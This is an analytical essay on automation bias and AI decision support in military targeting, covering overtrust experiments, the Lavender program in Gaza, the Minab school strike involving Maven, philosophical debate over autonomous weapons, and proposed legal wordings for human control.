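A weapon that fires when its estimate passes a threshold acts on that estimate directly. A decision-support system shows its estimate to a person, whose response depends on what she takes it to mean. If an analyst writes "naval headquarters" under a satellite photograph, her colleagues can assume that she has looked at the building and would have mentioned a playground if she had seen one. When a program prints the same words, both assumptions may be false. Like ELIZA's users, who had much less at stake, an operator who makes them anyway credits the program with judgement, because she reads its label or ranking as if a person who understood it had produced it.

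A confidence figure is just as easy to misread. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, then a US Air Force major general, described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence figure was 90%. Military Times reports that he called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A human analyst with that record would soon learn to express doubt, or her colleagues would stop listening to her.

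People can rely too much on a machine without crediting it with judgement. A driver who follows a navigation system into a river may not think it understands rivers. Psychologists use the broader term automation bias for the tendency to follow automated advice over better evidence. The difference matters for training because telling the driver how often the system is wrong might be enough, but an operator who credits a program with judgement also needs to know what information it doesn't use.

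### A robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reminded 135 people that mistakes could kill children, then had them play a drone operator in a simulation. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify the missing symbol. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. It agreed or disagreed at random.

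The participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. In 61.9% of cases, they also reversed the decision about whether to fire that their first answer implied.

They didn't follow the robot blindly, though. Let a be the share of right first answers that they gave up when it disagreed, and b the share of wrong ones. If their first answers were as accurate in these rounds as overall, then

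0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583 (answers changed)

0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538 (final answers right)

This gives a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.72. The participants gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. Those who changed their minds had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

Changing one's mind can also be reasonable. Suppose that a participant who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time and that their errors are unrelated. Once it disagrees, the odds that her own answer is right are

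(0.72 / 0.28) × (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.64

or a probability of about 39%, so she should switch. Her mistake is the 80%. She had no evidence for it, because nobody told the participants which answers had been right.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch, which suggests that they credited it with competence and weren't just being agreeable. But they gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just followed the robot's advice has a motive to think well of it. The robot's body mattered little. The robot had the same effect on a screen as in the room, and in a second experiment participants trusted the most human-like version only modestly more than the least human-like.

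The first experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have deferred to a stranger just as often. Horowitz and Kahn included that comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Eight groups then received a recommendation and could answer again, while a ninth got no advice. The eight groups covered every combination of source (a human analyst or an AI algorithm), confidence (high or low) and accuracy (right or wrong).

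Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. They measured what people already knew and didn't train anyone, so we can't conclude that a short course on AI would make an operator worse. Something else that goes with a little knowledge could explain the pattern.

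A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares participants from the US Military Academy with members of the general public on a similar task. Participants learn to check three features in a picture, which are the taper of the wings, the shape of the wingtips and the shape of the tail. The picture contains everything they need, so a careful participant can catch bad advice by looking again. But an officer who doubts the label "militant" can't check it by studying a man's photograph.

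*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2020 experiment in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from the results of a scan. Almost nobody chose person C unaided. Among those told that an AI had chosen C, 35% also chose C, and everyone who did so confirmed that they had trusted the AI. One wrote that "advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong". Because the experiment had only two groups, we can't tell whether participants would have followed any expert as readily as the AI, but their written answers come closer to showing what people believed about the machine than anything in the other studies.

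Removing a targeting system may not undo its influence on the people who used it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes without it, and made similar ones on ambiguous cases. If an army withdrew a faulty system, its analysts might still classify potential targets as the system did.

### Lavender

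In *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of October 2023. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that engineers had trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

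Abraham also drew on a guide to building such a machine, written by the commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The guide's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often, all of which are proxies. Before the war, frequent changes of address might have picked out a man in hiding. The bombing then caused a severe distribution shift by driving most of Gaza's people from their homes, after which nearly everyone fitted that description.

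According to the officers, the military checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that the program had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. It then approved the program for wide use. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no such affiliation. The number wrongly marked as lawful targets could be larger, because by the ICRC's test a group's recruiters and financiers remain civilians unless they also fight. One source said that the training data had included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. A check that counts affiliation as success would not detect these errors.

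One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure that the person was a man. This check would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but the officers reported mistakes that it would miss, such as marking a male police officer, a militant's brother, or a man with the same name and nickname as a militant.

Abraham wrote that staff treated the program's output "as if it were a human decision", but the officers' reasons suggest that they weren't simply crediting it with judgement. One told The Guardian, which published their accounts on the same day, that he had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. He trusted Lavender because it wasn't like a person. The military also had, or thought it had, an error rate for the program, and accepted it. An organisation can give a score the authority of a human decision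 without anyone believing that the program understands "militant".

Some of the reported harm came from the commanders' rules rather than the labels. The officers said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant, so bystanders would die even if every label were right.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

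A week later, The Guardian reported on a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at the same intelligence unit. He described a tool that finds new suspects by their similarity to known ones, and said that people made the decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military uses any such AI, though it isn't evidence of how carefully officers checked the results in the war that followed.

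Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2024 that Lavender appears to use positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases where engineers have a list of known members but no list of people known to be innocent. A program first learns to estimate the chance that a person with certain features, x, is on the list. The engineers then correct for the members who aren't on it:

P(member | x) = P(on the list | x) / c

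Here c is the share of all members who are on the list. Suppose c is 25%, and 20% of people who often change phones are on the list. The formula then puts the chance that such a person is a member at 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%. But this holds only if the list is a random sample of the members. If analysts had been especially good at finding members who often change phones and had listed half of them, the right answer would be 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%. Analysts can't tell from the list alone which figure is right.

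The military hasn't published the program or the sample behind the 90% figure, so outsiders can't check this. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender sorted people by proxies for membership, which involved no understanding of "civilian". The officers also say the army knew of the errors and gave its staff about 20 seconds to find them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck a wrongly labelled building in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, and children were in class.

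The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times reports that, in satellite images analysed by Amnesty International, a wall separating the school from the rest of the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school also had its own website.

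In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

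NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old pictures that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the painted walls of 2018. The officials' pictures may have been less sharp, or older than the newspaper's sources thought, or perhaps everyone believed they knew what the building was for and nobody looked closely.

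Late in February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite pictures and intelligence reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Officials told Bloomberg that it had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

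The site then went through the usual human review by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a school and worked independently, the error would get past all of them only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if all five take the building's purpose from the same database, they are likely to all miss the error. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification was high at every stage.

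A team that specialises in preventing civilian harm might have looked further. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had cut its team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. If such a team had three twelve-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could spend about 22 minutes on each, which is long enough to find a school's website, while one person could spend about two. The officials who described the cuts weren't sure that a review would have raised doubts about Minab.

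Counts of the dead differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a United Nations fact-finding mission's figure of 157 dead, including 123 children, and a separate UN communication in July that cited at least 168 deaths. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and first responders, counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

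The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026. Officials have said for months that the inquiry is nearly complete, but they plan to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The inquiry's known findings therefore come from anonymous sources.

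### Three accounts of the failure

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the people who compile target lists. They said that the compound had probably been on a list Central Command had built up over decades, and that analysts had either missed the school or failed to enter it in the database, although a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can read far more than people can. Just Security also reports that officials thought the error was unlikely to have originated with AI.

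The officials from the Pentagon's inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg in September also blamed old intelligence, but added that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven. These staff had expected it to flag stale information and inconsistencies, though the officials didn't know why.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also said that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contract doesn't promise.

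These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The former officials explain how a false entry got into the database and stayed there, while the inquiry's officials explain why nobody caught it in February. Palantir's denial could also be true, since a program can work as designed while its users rely on it for something it was not designed to do. All three groups have an interest in where the blame falls, and the former officials spoke in March, when the inquiry had barely begun.

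Staff who expected Maven to flag old information may have credited it with the understanding behind a human analyst's judgement. A competent analyst who sees a seven-year-old photograph in a target file will ask for a newer one, because she knows that buildings change and what will happen if this one has. But the staff may only have been wrong about a feature, thinking that Maven checked dates. A shop's till rejects an expired card by comparing two dates, and people rely on it without thinking that it understands money. We can't tell which mistake the staff made without knowing what they believed.

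Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was built into Maven. Military Times writes that Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, whereas Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, reports that a chatbot of this kind apparently had no decisive role in choosing the targets.

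Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the list if the database entry had been correct. In that case, the staff's trust in Maven would have done no harm there. Without Maven, planners using the same wrong entry could have made the same mistake more slowly, as analysts who reviewed the building earlier had done. The extra time might have saved the school if someone had used it to look at a new photograph. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that "haste can lead to errors," and she thought rushing was harder to excuse for targets planned in advance.

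The Minab strike is therefore poor evidence about whether a machine can understand "school" or "civilian". No public account shows that anyone used Maven to identify the building. Maven received the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" as a fact, and a clerk who copied the entry onto a list would have passed on the same error. Maven's reported accuracy at identifying objects, about 60% against 84% for human analysts, doesn't explain the strike, because the missiles hit a fixed site that people had classified years earlier.

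### More AI in the checks

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing target files before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon was committed to Maven well before these changes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo, reported three weeks after the strike, that promised the system stable funding.

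Checking old entries against new pictures and public listings is a sensible job for software. It directly addresses the failure in Minab, and the software doesn't need a deep understanding of the word "school", because a mismatch between a target file and a business listing is enough reason for a person to check again. It also makes the staff's earlier expectation partly true.

The danger is that reviewers will treat the absence of a flag as approval. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are really schools or clinics, and that human reviewers working alone would catch half of them and miss five. A program that catches 40% of them joins the process:

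- If the reviewers stay as careful as before, and their misses are unrelated to the program's, 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 get through.
- If the reviewers approve everything the program hasn't flagged, 10 × 0.6 = 6 get through, one more than without the program.

Holbrook and colleagues give some reason to fear the second outcome. When their robot agreed with participants, they kept their answers 98.8% of the time and felt about 16% more confident, although the robot agreed at random. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's original Maven project, warned in March of "short-circuiting critical human review". Evidence from real operations isn't encouraging so far either. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. That software had a different job from the new checks, and a rise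 in civilian harm after its introduction doesn't prove that it caused the rise.

Maven still can't correct the database. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, a person has to change the entry, or the next list of targets will include the school again.

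## Whether making fewer errors than humans would be enough

The people who reviewed the target in Minab presumably all understood the word "school", and the missiles still hit one. Some defenders of autonomous weapons conclude from failures like this that critics worry too much about what machines understand. Their argument is short:

1. What matters about a way of choosing targets is how many people it wrongly kills.
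2. Machines could wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do.
3. So armies may use such machines, and perhaps ought to, whether or not the machines understand "civilian".

Evidence about error rates can help show whether machines could kill fewer people, but it can't settle whether the number of wrongful deaths is all that matters.

### Arkin's case and Heller's

Ronald Arkin's 2013 paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* gave six reasons to expect that robots could spare civilians. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while it is unsure of a target. Its sensors may be better than human eyes and ears. It feels no anger or fear. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could report crimes by the soldiers it works with, which might deter them. And it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of people under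 stress of fitting new information to what they already expect. Arkin notes that this habit may have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. He thinks that robots can eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they meet international standards. He didn't propose using them in the counterinsurgency wars of the time. The uses he later named were high-intensity wars between states and a few specialised missions, such as clearing rooms and guarding the perimeter of Korea's demilitarised zone. If robots prove better at sparing civilians, he thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them.

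Several of his reasons don't require autonomy. A remotely piloted robot also puts no operator at risk, a person can monitor its sensor output, and a robot can report crimes without being armed. Some experts at the ICRC's 2014 meeting made the same point about many of the advantages people expected from autonomous weapons. The case for letting the machine choose the target therefore depends mostly on his arguments about emotion, scenario fulfilment and speed.

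In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls her anger, whereas real soldiers are often tired, frightened and biased. Heller expects machines to comply with the law better than people do one day. He thinks Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians, would then oblige states to use the machines.

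Heller also argues that the principle of distinction rarely requires anyone to know what another person is thinking. A uniform usually makes its wearer a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier surrenders by doing something recognisable, such as raising his hands, so an attacker has to detect that act rather than the wish to surrender.

Heller applies this to an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, he says, the task is to recognise objects. If they look real but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", the task is to understand a sentence, perhaps in a foreign language. But if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear, he concedes that a human soldier would do better than a machine, because the soldier would understand the mother's fear and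 see that the children were playing.

This concession matters more in some wars than in others. Heller may be right that intentions seldom matter when two uniformed armies meet in open country, but hard cases are normal in a district full of armed herders.

### How often people get it wrong

On 29 August 2021, American forces were leaving Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from a branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned that the group would attack again using a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

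That morning, Americans watching by drone saw a white Corolla stop at a building that analysts had linked to the group. They followed it around the city for about eight hours. They saw the driver and other men carry a bag and load the car with containers, which they took for explosives. Late in the afternoon the car pulled into a courtyard a few kilometres from the airport, and the drone crew fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

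The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and The New York Times found that he had been taking water home. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, at first called the strike "righteous". On 17 September, a week after the newspaper published its findings, the head of US Central Command said the strike had been a mistake. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. He also said the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but that viewers could easily have missed the child.

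This is nearly a textbook case of scenario fulfilment. Everyone involved knew what a civilian was, but they spent eight hours interpreting an aid worker's errands as preparations for an attack. The drone crew was in no danger, so self-preservation can't explain the error, although they feared for the people at the airport.

It is less clear that an autonomous weapon would have spared the family. A machine told to find a white Corolla that had visited a suspicious building would have found Ahmadi's. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, examined the strike and concluded that software might have helped to prevent it. The software they recommend warns people, for example when someone enters the target area or when the crew may have confused one vehicle with another, but it doesn't choose targets.

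Larry Lewis spent years studying why American forces kill civilians. In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, he found that about half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan occurred because soldiers mistook civilians for fighters and attacked them. The military had assumed that civilians died mainly because they were near a genuine target.

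In May 2011, after a week of daily insurgent attacks, soldiers in Kunar province saw figures digging on a ridge near a position the insurgents had attacked from. None of the figures wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon on his back. The soldiers opened fire, killing one girl and wounding four others. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry it. In Uruzgan province in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video told its crew that there were children in a convoy, but the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack, never learned of the warning. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

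Soldiers use proxies too. They fully understood the word "civilian" but still mistook these girls for men because the girls had bare heads. This supports Arkin and Heller. But a machine that never mistook civilians for fighters would have prevented only about half of the casualties, unless it also noticed bystanders whom soldiers miss.

Humans can also reduce their error rate. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures, for instance by studying normal daily life in an area before attacking anyone there. Lewis and Ilachinski report that harm to civilians fell by 20% within a year and kept falling, and CNA found that the changes did not appear to make the missions less effective. A machine that made fewer errors than soldiers did in 2008 might not make fewer than soldiers did in 2012. A fair comparison would be between the machine and soldiers who have good procedures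 and the best software for warning them.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Heller's evidence that machines can match people includes a program that sorts photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy and a detector that recognises certain guns with almost 95% certainty. How useful a 95% score is in a weapon depends on how rare the targets are.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, 200 of them fighters, and a recogniser correctly labels 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians.

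| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Civilians | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The recogniser flags 680 people, of whom 490, or 72%, are civilians. This happens even though it wrongly flags only one civilian in 20, because there are 49 civilians for every fighter. For 90% of the flagged people to be fighters, it could wrongly flag only about 21 of the 9,800 civilians, so it would have to correctly classify 99.8% of them.

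A soldier who was right about 95% of each group would do no better than the recogniser, so the arithmetic doesn't favour people over machines. But no soldier looks at 10,000 people. Suppose that intelligence has picked out 200 people, half of them fighters, and that soldiers judge each person with 90% accuracy. They flag 90 fighters and 10 civilians. The recogniser has half their error rate, but if its owners run it on the whole town, it wrongly flags 490 civilians, 49 times as many as the soldiers do.

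If the machine's owners ran it on the same 200 people, it would flag 95 fighters and only 5 civilians, and Arkin and Heller would be right. But whether a more accurate machine kills fewer civilians depends on how its owners use it, and because it is fast, they are tempted to use it on everyone. In Gaza, Lavender scored almost the whole population.

Heller also points out, correctly, that guided weapons are far more precise than older ones. But precision only helps a weapon hit what someone aims at, and it didn't help Ahmadi. CNA cites an earlier study of Afghanistan in which drones had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, despite their sharp cameras and precise missiles. The study attributed this to a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and procedures that had grown lax because everyone trusted the drone. The result applies only to that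 war and period, but it is a warning against judging a weapon by its specifications.

### Why nobody knows the error rates

To show that machines wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do, someone has to count the people each wrongly kills. Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of civilian harm as the share of strikes that harm civilians. In Afghanistan, American and international forces began to track such harm only in late 2008, seven years into the war. They did so at first to answer outside accusations, and their records were still imperfect.

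An error goes uncounted if nobody discovers it. If reporters had not visited Ahmadi's family, the records might still list him as a terrorist. *Mistakes in War*, a 2024 study of American counterterrorism, includes over-reliance on inadequate video among the faults of the military's investigations. An autonomous weapon could make this problem worse. If investigators check a strike against the weapon's own video, whatever in the video caused the weapon's error may mislead them too.

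Suppose, though, that the counts were perfect, and that 3% of soldiers' strikes harmed civilians against 2% of a machine's. A standard formula gives the number of strikes of each kind that an army would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The strikes would also have to be comparable. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that the rate depends on the setting, the type of operation and the enemy's tactics, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily reflect badly on a force. CNA sensibly recommends trying autonomous weapons first where there are few civilians, such as underwater. But weapons used there would have a lower rate than infantry in a city even if they were worse at telling civilians from combatants.

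The enemy can also affect the error rate. If fighters in the town learned which features the recogniser uses, and it then found only half of the fighters, it would flag 100 fighters and the same 490 civilians, raising the share of civilians among those flagged from 72% to 83%. Heller answers that pretending to be a civilian has always worked on soldiers too, or fighters would have given it up long ago. This is a good reply, but a trick that works on one copy of a program works on every copy, whereas soldiers differ from one another and talk about the tricks they have seen. Developers can update the program, but only after somebody notices the trick.

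It is also somewhat unclear which errors to count. Arkin and Heller usually measure success by compliance with the law, which excuses honest mistakes. CNA treats its cases from Kunar and Uruzgan as human errors, not war crimes, and the inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the Kabul strike. A weapon could therefore comply with the law as well as a law-abiding soldier does and still kill many civilians. CNA compares this with an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars but were never at fault.

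None of this proves that machines would do worse than humans. It is already plausible that they would do better in some settings, such as at sea, with a weapon that attacks only submarines. Nobody has the figures to support that claim for weapons used in towns, and Arkin himself said that the technical problems were profound.

### Killing for the right reasons

Some philosophers would object even if there were figures showing that machines make fewer errors than humans. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that killing in war requires acting for the right reasons, which a machine can't do. They imagine a racist who wants to murder members of an ethnic group and enlists when his country enters a just war against that group's state. He obeys every order and kills only lawful targets. He kills the same people a decent soldier would, yet most people feel that something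 is wrong with his conduct. If they are right, outcomes aren't all that matters. A machine lacks the racist's bad motive, but it still doesn't act for the right reasons.

Heller replies that the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so the reasons to examine are theirs. During the Cold War the US Navy had a deep-water mine, CAPTOR, that listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came within range. Nobody complained that it lacked moral motives. Purves and his colleagues had written that an autonomous weapon isn't inert like this, since its purpose is to decide who should live or die.

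Who is right seems to depend on how much people decided before using the weapon. If an admiral has good reason to attack every Soviet submarine, that reason covers each one the mine hits. A commander who sends a weapon into a village to kill fighters has a reason to kill a particular man only if he is a fighter, and she has left the weapon to determine whether he is. Heller's reply works for the mine but is weaker for the village, as it would be for a soldier who threw a grenade into a room without knowing who was there.

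### Dignity and respect

Christof Heyns, the former United Nations rapporteur, objected to letting machines decide to kill because of how it treats the victim. He wrote that a machine is "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and can't do justice to the gravity of the decision. He thought that a human being should make it afresh each time, and that leaving it to a machine may amount to treating the target as an object. Peter Asaro has similarly argued that people must not delegate the decision to an automated process, because only a human being can recognise the target as another human being and weigh whether to spare him. On this view, how someone is killed matters even when he is a lawful target.

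Heller answers that modern war is already like this. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't see the faces of the people below, and infantry who fire a barrage aim at an area. In "signature strikes", drone crews attack unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern. Most victims couldn't tell whether a person or a program had aimed the missile. Some might prefer a program, since a human killer could have shown mercy and chose not to.

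The comparison shows that anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on these grounds should also object to much else. One could accept that conclusion, so the comparison doesn't refute the objection, and signature strikes have attracted plenty of criticism. Heller admits that he can't rebut people who would forbid autonomous weapons however many lives they saved, because their premises differ from his. He can only point out how much harm their position might do to civilians, whom nobody had asked.

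In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow argues that the rule against attacking civilians rests on respect for other people as well as a wish to reduce deaths. In his view, soldiers owe this respect even to enemies they may kill, and it requires some relationship between the attacker and the target. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons violate this requirement. But he also says the case for them, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have acknowledged, and that killing fewer civilians would count strongly in their favour.

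He raises a difficulty for his own objection, which is that one could see the robot as a tool, so that the relationship holds between the officer who launches it and the people she means to kill. Heller presses this point. If a bombardier can respect people he will never see, it is hard to say why an officer who launches a robot can't. Perhaps the bombardier differs because he chose where the bomb would fall, but that is a difference in how much he knew, and an officer who confined a robot to a small area for ten minutes might know more.

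### If the machine did understand

Even if engineers built a weapon that understood "civilian", the objection from right reasons would still apply. The racist soldier also understands the word but lacks a decent motive, and understanding a term doesn't provide one.

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer object on grounds of dignity that an automated system has no conception of what it means to take a human life. A machine that had such a conception would meet their objection as they word it, but it wouldn't satisfy Heyns, who asks for a human being. His supporters would have to explain why a machine that grasped the gravity of killing should count for less than a bored conscript who doesn't. Mortality might be part of their answer, since a machine with backup copies doesn't face a comparable risk.

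If the machine understood more, Sparrow's objection might become stronger or weaker. Heller's best reply to all three objections is that the weapon is only a tool, and this becomes less convincing the more the machine understands. A machine that weighed reasons for itself could come between the officer and her target in a way that a torpedo can't, but the machine might itself be able to respect the target. Nobody can say whether the objection would become stronger or weaker without deciding whether such a machine would be a someone, and that would raise questions about sending it to war at all.

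These objections are mostly about the lack of a motive, a human being or a relationship between persons, not about whether the machine understands the word "civilian". Understanding matters mainly as a guide to reliability, and it matters most where error rates are least informative. A navy that knows only submarines trigger its mine can rely on the mine, which doesn't understand what a submarine is. But an army in a town where the enemy changes tactics every month can't know its system's error rate for next month, so it has to judge the system by how it reaches its labels, just as a doctor with an unusual patient has to judge a model's diagnosis by how the model reached it.

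Even philosophers who think that a machine's lack of moral reasons matters in itself may accept that saving enough lives would outweigh it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser write that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well do so. A fall from 1,000 to 900 would be a harder case, and an army would also struggle to detect a difference of that size.

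## Human judgement as a legal requirement

If an army can't measure its weapon's errors, the law could require the army to put a person in charge of what the weapon attacks. Most governments want a rule of this kind. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over its wording for about twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have joined. The wording determines what the person has to know and do. Under the weakest versions, the person might satisfy the rule by approving whatever label the machine shows.

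### Four ways to word the rule

Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Article 36 fears that there may be a "moral deficit" in the use of force if people lose control over how weapons identify and select targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) want this control to ensure that someone answers for an attack and that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), users also need a "functional understanding" of the system, which is roughly the understanding the miners had of the canary.

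The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (version of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari 2026) requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy radars in a particular valley may have exercised enough judgement before launch, without seeing any of the radars.

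The Red Cross asks for control over a weapon's effects. Its delegate said in September 2026 that existing law doesn't necessarily demand direct control of the weapon itself, but that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects in each attack. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes her remarks.

In March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed a fourth wording, "good faith human judgement and care". Varella (2026) reports this in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, writing for a peace group that campaigns against these weapons.

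None of these phrases has a settled legal meaning, so the answers in the table are interpretations.

| Wording | What the person must know | What she must be able to do | Is approving a label enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control | What the weapon responds to and what it will do in this place | Choose or limit the targets, and intervene | No, unless she can check the label |
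| Control over effects | What the weapon is likely to hit in this attack | Direct and limit the effects | No, but she may not need to see a label if she has limited the attack well |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Depends on the weapon and the mission | Depends on the weapon and the mission | Possibly |
| Good-faith judgement and care | Whatever a careful person would find out | Act honestly on what she believes | Probably, if she had no reason to doubt it |

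The last wording is weak because honest people can approve a false label. "Care" might require them to ask for a newer photograph, but the phrase leaves that open to interpretation. Many delegations told the Americans that the wording wasn't enough to protect civilians.

### What the experts agreed

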